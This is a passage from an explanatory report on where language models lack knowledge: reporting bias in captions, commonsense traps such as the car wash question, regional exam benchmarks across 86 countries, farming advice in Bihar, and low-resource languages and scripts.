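People supplied what the instructions asked for and little else. When asked for longer captions, they wrote more about what they already tended to mention, but did not add what they usually left out. This kind of missing knowledge is unusually easy to collect, because almost anyone can provide it. Thinking of what to ask for is harder, because the person who writes the instructions takes the same things for granted.

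How much such captions improve a model is less certain. Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, to match the share that the new instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary training data. The 3.7-point difference is about 19 pictures in a test of 507, and the counting examples came from an existing set of questions, not from newly written captions. They lacked the resources to train a model from scratch on the new kind of caption.

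Training on images does not necessarily close the sensory gap. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) found that models with visual training had no clear or systematic advantage over text-only models on questions about how things look, feel and taste.

### Everyday errors in 2026

Language models now correctly answer many of the trick questions about everyday life that they used to get wrong. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, on which nine people averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) records that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% by September 2026.

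Errors about pictures have lasted longer. In *CueClash* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, both at low reasoning effort, correctly answered about 76% and 81% of questions about three-dimensional scenes. Their answers tended to reflect how things looked in the flat picture, for example when comparing the sizes of objects at different distances. This tendency almost disappeared when the models got a map with coordinates instead of the picture.

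Counting accuracy varies widely between models. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) found that Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at around 80% accuracy up to about 150 dots, but GPT-5 mini did so only up to seven dots. Three-dimensional scenes are harder. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) asked people and models to count the objects of each colour in a scene. People got all the counts right 93.3% of the time, and the best model did so 7.2% of the time.

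Captions leave out position and number, so reporting bias may contribute to these errors. However, none of the three studies traces the errors to captions, and the way models process images could matter just as much.

The best-known remaining error in text involves a car wash. In February 2026, a social media user asked four assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash a car. All four said to walk. Wunderlich then put the question to 53 models and 10,000 people in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Only five of the models were right every time, and 71.5% of the people said to drive. So even people who certainly know that the car has to be there don't always think of it.

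A model that says "drive" may not have thought of it either, because it might just favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore tested ten models on 100 pairs of questions. In one version of each pair an unstated condition applies, and in the other a small edit removes it, much as if the user were going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Their score is

S = p_A − p_R,

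where p_A is how often the model chooses the action that the condition requires when the condition applies, and p_R is how often it chooses that action when the condition doesn't. A model that always says "drive" scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The human raters scored 0.87, which is somewhat flattering because the team used their ratings to select the questions.

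In a July 2026 test, all ten models applied conditions that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. The exception was conditions like the car wash, where some object has to be present. The models respected these 73% of the time, against 92% to 100% for other kinds. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The error is common but not universal, since two of the ten models almost never made it. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

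Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash in tests of seven open models. The preference for walking faded with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car made the models favour driving more at every distance, but it did not override the effect of distance. Six of the seven switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

This looks like a failure to apply knowledge, the last of the four states of a fact. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue for that reading in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, using 1,145 requests that are impossible for some everyday reason, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. This figure does not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team rewrote and selected the requests to make a strong model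 fail.

When Wu and colleagues asked four of the models again without the misleading framing, the models corrected over 90% of their answers. However, the team repeated only the requests where the model had noticed the problem the first time and complied anyway, so it is unsurprising that these models knew the relevant fact. The result provides little evidence about the cases where a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and about 60% of those from several other models.

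Wu and colleagues report that telling a model to first check whether a request is feasible helps a lot. But they measured this only on impossible requests, where a model that became more likely to reject any request would also score better. Li and colleagues used paired questions and found that similar instructions produced a reliable improvement in only one of 12 comparisons.

Reporting bias seems a likely source of shared blind spots, because every developer's corpus omits the same obvious things. Wu and colleagues found that the weaker models failed on largely the same requests and that Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the others. But they used raw Jaccard overlap, which is high by chance whenever two models fail often, as with the Arabic facts. Chance alone could therefore produce much of the pattern. The two weakest models failed to avoid 88% and 91% of the traps, so their overlap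 would be about 0.81 even if their failures were independent, compared with about 0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

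## Local knowledge: examination questions from 86 countries

Writers everywhere leave out what everyone knows, so reporting bias affects every country's web pages. Gaps in local knowledge vary more between countries. Drivers in Athens know the Greek traffic rules, but few people outside Greece have a reason to write about them. Examinations are a convenient test of such knowledge because local teachers and officials have already written the questions and settled the answers.

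*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects over 220,000 examination questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. The first version, *INCLUDE* (2024), covered 44 languages and 52 countries. The new questions come from school and university exams, professional certification exams, and licence tests such as driving tests. About 78% had not been published before, so models are less likely to have memorised them. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Native speakers checked the text, and GPT-5.5 translated every question into English.

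GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into four kinds:

- Some have the same answer everywhere ("region-agnostic"), such as which part of the eye turns light into nerve impulses.
- Some have an answer that depends on the country ("region-conditional"), such as the ages that juvenile criminal law covers.
- Some ask for a widely documented regional fact ("region-anchored"), such as the capital of Ghana.
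- Some ask for a fact found mainly in local sources ("region-embedded"), such as which rhythm accompanies a particular village dance.

A model can get the second kind wrong by using another country's rules. *Beyond translation*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university that led the project, describes a chatbot that is asked in Greek about local traffic regulations and replies in fluent Greek, but bases its answer on UK law.

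### Asking the same question in two languages

If a model fails a question in Twi, a Ghanaian language, it may not know the fact or may not understand Twi well enough. Asking the same question in English helps to show which. One Dutch question asks where most Dutch people went on holiday around 1960 (the answer is the Netherlands and Belgium). When four of Google's open Gemma models were asked it in Dutch and in English, one happened to be right in both languages, one only in Dutch, one only in English, and one in neither.

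| Model | In Dutch | In English | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Right | Right | It knows the fact |
| Gemma 3 4B | Wrong | Right | It knows the fact but is weaker in Dutch |
| Gemma 3 12B | Right | Wrong | It recalls the fact better in Dutch, or the translation is poor |
| Gemma 4 26B | Wrong | Wrong | It lacks the fact |

These explanations are unreliable for a single question, and the method is informative only over many. If a model's answers were independent random guesses, it would be right in both languages 1 time in 16, in only one 6 times in 16, and in neither 9 times in 16. It would also be odd if the four-billion-parameter model had learned a fact that a newer and much larger one had not.

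Even then, a model that does worse in the local language might be weak in the language generally or might have trouble recalling regional facts in it. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with

Δ = D_spec − D_agn.

Of the regional questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly in English, it gets 57.5% wrong in the local language. For questions with the same answer everywhere, the share is 54.2%, only 3.3 percentage points lower. The largest such gap among the 24 models was 5.8 points. So when a model answers a regional question correctly in English but not in the local language, the main reason is usually weakness in the language.

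### How the commercial models did

The table gives the percentage of right answers, first in the local language and then in English. Every language counts equally in these averages.

| Kind of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | 81.1 / 75.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 77.0 / 76.0 | 72.1 / 73.2 |
| Depends on the country | 77.7 / 69.7 | 76.2 / 71.6 | 75.9 / 67.7 | 64.8 / 64.4 |
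| Widely documented | 86.4 / 81.7 | 86.1 / 82.5 | 83.3 / 82.2 | 79.4 / 80.4 |
| Mainly local | 75.2 / 63.3 | 72.5 / 63.4 | 67.0 / 60.8 | 62.5 / 55.7 |

In the local language, the commercial models averaged 14.5 points lower on mainly local facts than on widely documented ones, and the open models averaged 14.4 points lower. Scarce documentation is a natural explanation, but the kinds of question also differ in difficulty. All four commercial models did better on widely documented regional facts than on questions with the same answer everywhere, which include a lot of mathematics and science.

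Across all regional questions, the commercial models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the local language than in English. Eighteen of the 20 open models did better in English, by up to 11 points. The commercial models' results could mean that they recall local facts better in the local language.

In the table, however, Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored 5.6 points higher in the local language on questions with the same answer everywhere. Gemini is unlikely to be better at biology in the other languages than in English, so the translations probably spoiled some questions. The largest subject in the collection is language and linguistics, with about 28,000 questions, and a question about Polish spelling may make no sense in English.

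One can allow for this by taking each model's local-language advantage on mainly local facts and subtracting its advantage on questions with the same answer everywhere. That leaves 5 to 8 points for each of the four commercial models, so there may be a real effect. But translation probably distorts questions about folk customs more than questions about biology, in which case even these figures are too high.

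Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, made a similar comparison with about 80 models in 13 languages. They had native speakers check both the translations and whether each question really was about local culture. Their measure is

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap,

where each gap is a model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English. LocalGap uses questions about local culture, and GlobalGap uses questions that need no local knowledge. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, on which one extra point multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7.

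On general questions, the models always did better in English. For Telugu and Nepali, GlobalGap averaged −1.22 and LocalGap −0.27, so the models also did better in English on local culture, but by a much smaller margin. KnowledgeGap was therefore +0.95, about the same as for Chinese (+0.92). KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of all model-language combinations.

Translation could again explain some of this. The general questions came from a set written in English, while the cultural questions came from local examinations. If translation degrades questions, models will do better on general questions in English and on cultural questions in the local language, which makes KnowledgeGap positive even if the models recall facts equally well in both languages. The native speakers' checks reduce this problem only for the cultural questions.

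Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that poor performance in a local language often reflects weak language ability rather than missing cultural knowledge. KnowledgeGap measures which language gives better access to what a model knows, but a model that knew very little about Nepal could still have a large KnowledgeGap. The study also excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, and it included no Ghanaian or Nigerian languages, for which Romanou and colleagues found the largest gaps.

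### Knowledge-dark items

Romanou and colleagues call a regional question knowledge-dark if 23 models, taken together, do no better than chance on it in either the local language or English. They exclude questions whose answer depends on the country, because a model could fail those by applying the wrong country's rules. Of the remaining regional questions, 13.6% are knowledge-dark.

| Country | Questions | Dark | Models at chance | Models below chance |
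|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2% | 17.6% | 16.6% |
| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Ethiopia | 2,013 | 25.3% | 9.2% | 16.1% |
| Iran | 7,175 | 16.8% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Kenya | 2,189 | 15.2% | 6.5% | 8.7% |
| Qatar | 259 | 37.5% | 4.6% | 32.8% |

Qatar, Israel and Hungary also have high shares, but each share is based on at most 259 questions. Among countries with thousands of questions, Ghana and Nigeria have unusually high shares.

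The last column is the most relevant to shared errors. If the models knew nothing about a question and guessed independently, about a quarter of them would be right. When significantly fewer are right, many must have preferred a wrong option. This happened on about half of the dark items in Ghana and Nigeria. One possible reason, also suggested for the island ferry, is that models without the specific fact choose whatever fits the general pattern. Another is that the answer key is wrong.

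Dark items are also weaker evidence about the best models than their name implies. At most four of the 23 models are commercial, and half of the 20 open models in the study have fewer than nine billion parameters. A question could count as dark even if all four commercial models and at most one other got it right, because five out of 23 is only 22%.

Romanou and colleagues do not report how the commercial models did on the dark items, but their figures can be used to calculate how often each model was wrong in both languages across all regional questions, including those that depend on the country. The share was 17.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 18.8% for GPT-5.5, 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 24.1% for GPT-5.4-mini. The true share of facts they lack is probably somewhat higher, since some right answers will have been lucky guesses. These averages don't show whether the models fail on the same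 questions, but the results for individual questions are public, so someone could check.

### Missing knowledge or faulty questions

Asking in English is supposed to rule out weak language ability as the cause of an error. This only works if GPT-5.5 translated the question correctly. Many of the questions from Ghana and Nigeria are in languages with little text online, such as Dagbani and Tyap. If GPT-5.5 mistranslated a Dagbani question, a model that knew the fact could fail in Dagbani because it reads the language poorly, and then fail in English because the translation is wrong. The question would count as dark even though the model knew the fact. No one checked all the translations, so it is unclear how often this happened, but it would happen most in the languages GPT-5.5 knows least well, which would raise the dark shares in Ghana and Nigeria.

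Some of the original questions look faulty too. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 90.5% on the questions in Nepali but only 31.7% on those in Galician, where no other model did better. Galician is closely related to Portuguese, so errors in the questions or the answer key seem a much more likely cause than the language. In Oromo, an Ethiopian language, Gemini scored 23.3% and the best model was the tiny Gemma 3 4B, with 27.0%. That could mean no model handles Oromo well, but a scrambled answer key would produce the same result.

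One Dutch biology question shows how a defect in a question can look like shared ignorance. It asks which component would turn "this food chain" into a cycle, but the food chain is missing. The answer key gives "inorganic matter". Across 34 open models, each asked in Dutch and English, only four of the 68 answers matched the key, compared with 17 expected from guessing. Many models probably chose "decomposers", another option. This question has the same answer everywhere, so it isn't one of the dark items, but a regional question with the same defect could easily be one.

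GPT-5.5 labelled each fact as widely documented or mainly local by judging how scarce it is in global sources, without measuring how often it appears there. It may have labelled some facts as local because they were unfamiliar to it. Other models trained on similar text would then do badly on those facts almost by definition. GPT-5.5 labelled the Dutch question about holidays in 1960 as widely documented, but a similar question about the favourite destinations of Dutch skiers as mainly local.

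Two human experts independently labelled 100 of the questions and agreed on 76. GPT-5.5 agreed with each expert about 80% of the time on average, so its labels are about as consistent as human ones. However, the experts, like GPT-5.5, judged scarcity without measuring it. Counting relevant documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia questions, would be a better test.

The multiple-choice format makes questions easier, because a model can recognise an answer it could not have produced or rule out implausible options. It also increases agreement between models that are wrong, because there are only three wrong options. If two models each pick one of them at random, they will agree a third of the time.

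The dark items are candidate blind spots. Some are probably real, and the concentration in Ghana and Nigeria fits how little text in these countries' languages is online. But a teacher who speaks the language would have to check each question, its answer key and its translation before anyone could say how many are real.

### Advice for farmers in Bihar

Examination results do not measure how well models give practical help. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026), Singh, Ganesh and colleagues at Digital Green, which runs an advice service for farmers, studied farming advice for the Indian state of Bihar. They report that general models tend to give advice such as "apply fertilizer appropriately", when a rice farmer needs to know to apply 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting.

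The ratios of plant nutrients are the same from one country to another, but pests, approved pesticides and planting dates vary. Advice on rice pests, for example, differs substantially between Bihar and Western Kenya because the pests and the regulations differ. The count of knowledge-dark items leaves out questions whose answers depend on the country, and many farming questions are of this kind. A low share of knowledge-dark items would therefore not show that a model's farming advice is safe.

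Four agricultural experts corrected models' answers to real farmers' questions, adding details such as local planting calendars and approved products. The experts agreed with one another on more than 90% of doses and application rates, but less often on matters of practice, such as whether to use organic or chemical methods. The team then split the corrected answers into single facts and trained GPT-4o Mini on them.

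The model's answers contained 26.2% of the experts' facts before training and 50.3% afterwards. A combined score, which also counts how many of the model's statements match the experts' facts, rose less, from 37.2% to 51.8%. If the team calculated that score from the overall averages, the share of the model's statements that matched fell from about 64% to 53%. The trained model would then be giving more of the right details but also more that the experts had not listed, some of which could be wrong.

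The model may already have known some doses and left them out, much as caption writers leave out positions until someone asks for them. Training on precise advice would then have taught it what to mention, so the gain does not prove that it had lacked the facts. GPT-4o Mini is also a small, older model, and the team was testing its own product. Still, the general model's advice omitted about three quarters of what local experts considered important, and collecting their knowledge recovered a good part of it.

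The quality of the training facts mattered as well as their number. Training on about 12,000 facts from experts worked better than training on 62,000 from mixed sources, which included manuals, video transcripts and text written by other models. However, the model reached its best precision with 130,000 synthetic facts. Alternatively, a model can look things up. *AgriRegion* (Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches only verified advice from local agricultural services, so that farmers do not get advice meant for another climate. The system works only if the local service has written its advice down.

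Evidence from medicine is harder to interpret. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and rated about one in five as high-risk. Those conversations could be risky for many reasons besides missing local knowledge, including general medical errors.

Testing that cause would require answers specific to one country. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) uses Nigeria's national guidance on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis to judge five small models' answers. Each question has one clinical point the answer must include and a list of statements it must not make. The study rates language quality separately, so that a fluent but wrong answer doesn't pass for a good one.

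## Languages with little writing online: questions about 300 scripts

Models failed unusually many examination questions from Ghana and Nigeria, both in the local language and in English. People there speak hundreds of languages, most of which have little text online. A model trained on little text in a language may read it badly, and it also lacks information written only in that language. More text of any kind in the language could help the model read it, but only text by people who know the place can supply the missing information.

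### How much text each language has

Common Crawl publishes each language's share of the pages in every crawl. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the shares and numbers of speakers for 30 languages in the March 2026 crawl, but not for Hindi or Swahili. *Chitrakshara* (2026) gives a share of about 0.2% for Hindi, and *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026) gives more than 600 million speakers. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports a share below 0.1% for Swahili, and *AfrIFact* (2026) gives 71 to 106 million speakers.

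| Language | Speakers | Share of crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1.5 billion | 41% |
| Hindi | over 600 million | about 0.2% |
| Swahili | 71–106 million | below 0.1% |
| Tamil | 85 million | 0.049% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 million | 0.003% |
| Icelandic | 370,000 | 0.038% |

The number of speakers explains surprisingly little about how many web pages a language has. Tamil has about 230 times as many speakers as Icelandic but only 1.3 times as many pages. Much depends on which language people use when they write online. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers and a share of 0.010%, and Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine web is mostly in English. Some of what Tagalog speakers know is therefore online in English.

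The shares are also rough. They count pages, not words, as *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) notes. The program that detects each page's language covers only 160 languages, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025), and probably undercounts languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

The crawl may also differ a lot from the web as a whole. OBDILCI (2025), an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that about 20% of web content is in English and 3.8% is in Hindi. The Hindi figure is nearly 20 times Hindi's share of the crawl. OBDILCI relies partly on statistics about speakers and internet access, so that figure could be too high. If it is roughly right, a lot of Hindi writing online is in places the crawler does not reach.

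Even the pages a corpus does contain may come from few writers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 and 7.0% of the Hausa pages, compared with 0.2% of the Chinese pages. A model trained on such a corpus therefore learns a considerable amount of its Uyghur from state media.

For years, researchers described these differences with six classes, from 0 (almost no data) to 5 (plenty), that Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2020. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) still uses them and lists Hindi in class 4, Tamil in class 3, and Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba in class 2. The classes are now mainly of historical interest because they predate most of today's multilingual corpora. *ABAQUS* (2026) replaces them with a numerical index built from many kinds of resources.

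### What a small share does to a model

Burkert and colleagues measured how well 53 models handle these languages. In one test, a model translated an English text into another language and back, and three other models compared the result with the original. Across 29 languages, scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of the crawl. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2,000 pages to 20,000 is as large a step as going from 20 million to 200 million. Fijian, at 0.0001%, has about 2,000 pages in a crawl of two billion, so a modest effort to collect more text could noticeably improve how well models handle it. The gap between languages is also shrinking with each generation of models.

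Grammar was harder for the models than translation. Linguists wrote sentences for each language, half of them with an error, and the models had to say whether each sentence was correct. One Fijian sentence about eating fish uses the verb *kana* (to eat) where the grammar requires *kania* (to eat something). The best model scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, or about 68% correct. Most of the models' mistakes were accepting sentences that contained errors.

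These scores exaggerate how bad the models are, because the linguists kept only sentences that at least two of five models from five developers got wrong, and then chose the hardest of those. The test was therefore built from shared errors. It shows that such errors exist in all 30 languages, including English, but doesn't measure how common they are.

### Why an unfamiliar script costs more

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. To build the list, developers usually start with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a large sample. For example, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", which then merges with "e" to form "the". Common English words end up as single tokens, so English needs only about one token for every five letters.

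Adlam is an alphabet that two teenagers in Guinea invented in the 1980s to write Fulani, a West African language. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has included it since 2016. Computers store each Adlam letter as four bytes. If the text used to build the tokenizer contained too little Adlam for those bytes to be merged, the model receives four tokens per letter, about 20 times the English rate of one fifth of a token.

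*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) found that Adlam needed 20.9 times as many tokens per character as English, averaged over the tokenizers of GPT-4o, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4. The median for 45 scripts was 8.6, and the highest figure was 31.7, for the Limbu script of the eastern Himalaya. Developers charge by the token and limit how many tokens a model can take in at once, so a document in Adlam is expensive to process and reaches the limit quickly.

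Fukui describes this as the extra price of the same content, which is only roughly right. The measure counts tokens per written character, and in Limbu a consonant and its vowel sign form one character. A Limbu character often holds as much as two English letters, so 31.7 overstates the extra price of a message. The figure should be more accurate for an alphabet such as Adlam. Fukui's statement that 40 million people use Adlam is also doubtful. That is probably the number of Fulani speakers, many of whom write the language in Latin or Arabic letters.

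The study also reports that all four tokenizers fall back on single bytes for 124 of 281 scripts. Fukui assumed this for 99 of them because they have no Unicode numbers. Fukui counts 44 scripts in current use that lack these numbers. This is a more basic obstacle than tokenization, because people can share writing in these scripts only as pictures or in a special font.

A model can learn a language even when the tokenizer splits its text into single bytes, if it sees enough of that text. But tokenizers handle rare scripts poorly because there is little text in them, and the same shortage limits what a model can learn.

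### Ten questions about each of 300 scripts

Fukui also tested in English what models know about writing systems. The test covered 300 living and extinct scripts, with ten yes-or-no questions about each. Two questions were about the direction of writing. Others were about, for example, whether the script has more than 200 signs, began as pictures, uses diacritics (marks added to letters) or is used for religious purposes. Each model answered all 3,000 questions with only yes or no. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 74.5% right, GPT-4o 79.4%, Grok-3-mini 81.5% and DeepSeek-V3 81.2%.

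On 172 questions, all four models were wrong. In 137 of these cases they answered that the script has a feature that it lacks according to Fukui's answer key, and in 35 they answered that it lacks a feature it has. Religious use accounted for 75 of the 172, and in all 75 the models wrongly answered yes. Fukui's explanation is that the web has many descriptions of famous sacred scripts such as Hebrew but few of the everyday use of lesser-known ones, which would have taught all four models that an unfamiliar script is probably sacred.

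That all four gave "the same wrong answer" means little here, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The number of shared errors is more informative, if one compares it with chance. The models' error rates were 25.5%, 20.6%, 18.5% and 18.8%. If they erred independently, all four would be wrong on

0.255 × 0.206 × 0.185 × 0.188 = 0.18%

of the questions, or between five and six out of 3,000. This is too low a standard, because some kinds of question were much harder than others. Using the error rates for each of the ten kinds separately gives about 20.

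| | Religious use | Other nine features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found | 75 | 97 | 172 |

There are still more than eight times as many shared errors as chance predicts. For religious use, though, the excess could arise just because the models answer "yes" too readily. Suppose the right answer is "no" for 180 of the 300 scripts, and the models made all their mistakes on those. Their error rates on the 180 scripts would then be 92%, 83%, 83% and 64%, and chance alone would make all four wrong on about 74. The true number of "no" answers may be different, but the example shows that the 75 shared errors could come from one shared assumption about scripts and religion rather than 75 separate gaps in knowledge. Allowing for the same tendency in the other nine features would also raise the number of shared errors expected by chance, though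 probably not to 97.

Fukui's other main result is weaker than it looks. For each feature, Fukui calculated how much more often a model wrongly said "yes" than a guesser who knew only how common the feature is, and did the same for wrong "no" answers. These differences correlated at 0.85 to 0.98 between models. For wrong "yes" answers, the measure is

d = FPR − p,

where FPR is the share of scripts without the feature to which the model ascribes it, and p is the share of all scripts that have it. The trouble is that p is the same for every model. Take one feature that 80% of scripts have and another that 10% have. If two models wrongly say "yes" about 15% of the time on both, each gets −65 points on the first and +5 on the second. They appear to agree strongly, but only because the calculation subtracted the same numbers from both. Fukui mentions that uncorrected error rates agree less, which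 is what one would expect if the correction creates part of the agreement. Each correlation also rests on just ten features.

Comparing by script avoids this problem. The models' accuracies on the 300 scripts correlated with one another at 0.37 to 0.58, so the models had a moderate tendency to do badly on the same scripts.

### When the answer key may be wrong

The answer key comes from Fukui's own database, which Fukui built with help from Claude, and some of the answers look doubtful. It lists Arabic and hiragana (one of the Japanese scripts) as not using diacritics, although Arabic has optional vowel marks and hiragana has a mark that turns "ka" into "ga". It also lists Egyptian demotic as not written from right to left, although it was. All four models were probably right on these questions.

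Religious use is the most debatable feature. The answer key has "no" for Manchu because the script was not primarily religious, but people used it to copy Buddhist scriptures, so "yes" is a fair answer if the question is whether it served religion. Fukui acknowledges that another expert could reasonably answer differently for Manchu and Mongolian, and repeats the analysis without religion, which leaves 62 wrongly ascribed features and 35 wrongly denied ones. This imbalance is still hard to interpret. Features such as having over 200 signs are probably uncommon, so a model has more chances to ascribe them wrongly than to deny them wrongly.

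As with INCLUDE-2.0, some of the shared errors are therefore probably mistakes in the answer key, but how many is unknown. Specialists in writing systems could find out by answering the 172 questions without seeing the key, which would be far less work than checking the whole database.

The choice of models also limits the findings. Two were small, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were old by 2026. A current frontier model might get many of the 172 right.

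Fukui also did not examine any training text. The models could share an assumption about sacred scripts because they were trained on the same web pages, or because they interpret a vague question in the same way. One could help separate these explanations by counting how often web pages about, say, the Thaana script of the Maldives mention religion versus government.

The study's title refers to a longer causal chain, in which empires reduced the number of people using a script, those fewer people wrote less text for the web, and tokenizers therefore handle the script badly. The last step is well supported. Among the 45 scripts, the number of speakers explained 43% of the variation in tokenizer inefficiency, and adding the amount of web text raised this to 79%. The link from empires to tokenizers is much less certain, and Fukui calls the evidence for it "suggestive rather than confirmatory".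 One 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.006 to 0.756, but a more cautious one runs from −0.044 to 0.667, which includes zero.

### Collecting speech and text

Several projects are now collecting data in these languages, and many record speech because there is so little text. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents open software from Meta that transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages, about ten times as many as Common Crawl's language detector can label.

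*VAANI* (2026) reports on recordings made district by district in India, in which people describe pictures in their own words. The project has 14,868 hours of Hindi and 851 hours of Tamil. Transcription is the bottleneck. The team has transcribed 957 hours of the Hindi (6%) and 24 hours of the Tamil (3%). In the district of Srinagar, it has recorded 111 hours and transcribed none. Software can transcribe the rest, but it is likely to make the most mistakes in the languages with the least data.

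*WorldSpeech* (2026) compares its own hours of speech with the largest earlier corpus for each language.

| Language | Largest earlier corpus | WorldSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1,620 | 1,707 |
| Swahili | 392 | 1,006 |
| Amharic | 22 | 40 |
| Kinyarwanda | 2,002 | 32 |

Kinyarwanda has far fewer speakers than Swahili or Amharic and hardly any web pages, but it had the most recorded speech of the four languages before WorldSpeech. Its 2,002 hours come from Common Voice, a project in which volunteers read sentences aloud. A well-organised campaign can evidently make up for a small web presence, at least in the number of hours recorded.

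*The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports 19 billion tokens of text in 40 African languages, along with 12,628 hours of audio. The text collection is large for these languages but would make up less than 0.2% of a ten-trillion-token corpus. It is also uneven, with 2.94 billion tokens of Amharic and only 109 million of Bambara. The 2.36 billion tokens reported for Yoruba are hard to reconcile with other counts. *AfrIFact* reports 239 megabytes of Yoruba text in MADLAD, a large web corpus, which is at most about 239 million tokens even if every byte is a token. Most of the Lab's Yoruba text must therefore come from other sources or repeat the same text, and its value for local knowledge depends on which of these is true.

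New web corpora often repeat text from existing ones. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a model built mainly for Tamil, found that 58% of the Tamil text in one corpus, C4, also appeared in another, CulturaX. Sentences making up about 79% of the Tamil text in a third, CC-100, were already in the larger crawls. Developers who choose different corpora may therefore train on largely the same Tamil pages.

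Finding pages that the crawler has missed avoids this. Between October 2024 and September 2025, 67 volunteers helped Common Crawl add over 4,700 addresses of non-English pages to the list its crawler starts from. That is few compared with two billion pages, but each address can lead to a whole site that nobody had linked to.

### Local knowledge or only the language

Much of this material teaches a model the language and little else. *OpenBibleTTS*, for example, has 3,469 hours of Bible readings in 37 languages. A model can learn from it how Hausa sounds, but the content is the same in Hausa as in Tamil and was already in training corpora. Common Voice recordings add only speech, because the speakers read sentences that were already written. Translated text has the same limitation, because translating an English article about diabetes into Hausa adds no information about northern Nigeria.

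People who describe pictures choose their own words, so they may name a local tool or dish that no text mentions. But they still talk about what the picture shows. Someone who sees a photograph of a rice field has no particular reason to say when farmers in the district plant, and because of reporting bias, most people probably won't. A project has to ask for that kind of knowledge, as Digital Green did in Bihar.

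Language data can still be worth collecting first. Translated text could fix many of the errors that models make on regional questions they can already answer in English, even if it adds no local facts. Better speech recognition would also let people transcribe radio programmes and interviews, if the speakers agree, and these contain things that nobody has written down.

To measure how much each kind of material contributes, researchers could train one copy of a model on translated text and another on an equal amount of text that speakers composed themselves, then test both on examination questions from the region, in the local language and in English. If a model learns only the language from translated text, the first copy should improve about equally on biology and village customs in the local language, and hardly at all in English. The second should improve more on customs than on biology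 in both languages.

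## Oral knowledge: the uses of medicinal plants

Even text written by local people contains only what they chose to write down. Many healers, farmers and builders teach by talking, and the large speech collections include little of this teaching. The best-measured oral knowledge is about medicinal plants, because botanists have asked people about them for centuries and published the answers.

### Most recorded uses belong to one language

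Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte, biologists at the University of Zurich, published the best-known study in 2021. They analysed 12,495 medicinal uses of 3,597 plant species in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. Earlier researchers had documented these uses, according to Popular Science's *Indigenous languages hold the keys to medicinal forest libraries*. Cámara-Leret and Bascompte linked each use to the Indigenous languages whose speakers were recorded as knowing it, covering 236 languages in all.

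According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *A neglected threat to ethnobotany*, the researchers decided whether two languages shared a use by sorting ailments into 20 broad categories, such as the digestive system or dental health. If speakers of one language take a plant for diarrhoea and speakers of another take it for stomach ulcers, that counts as one shared use because both ailments are digestive.

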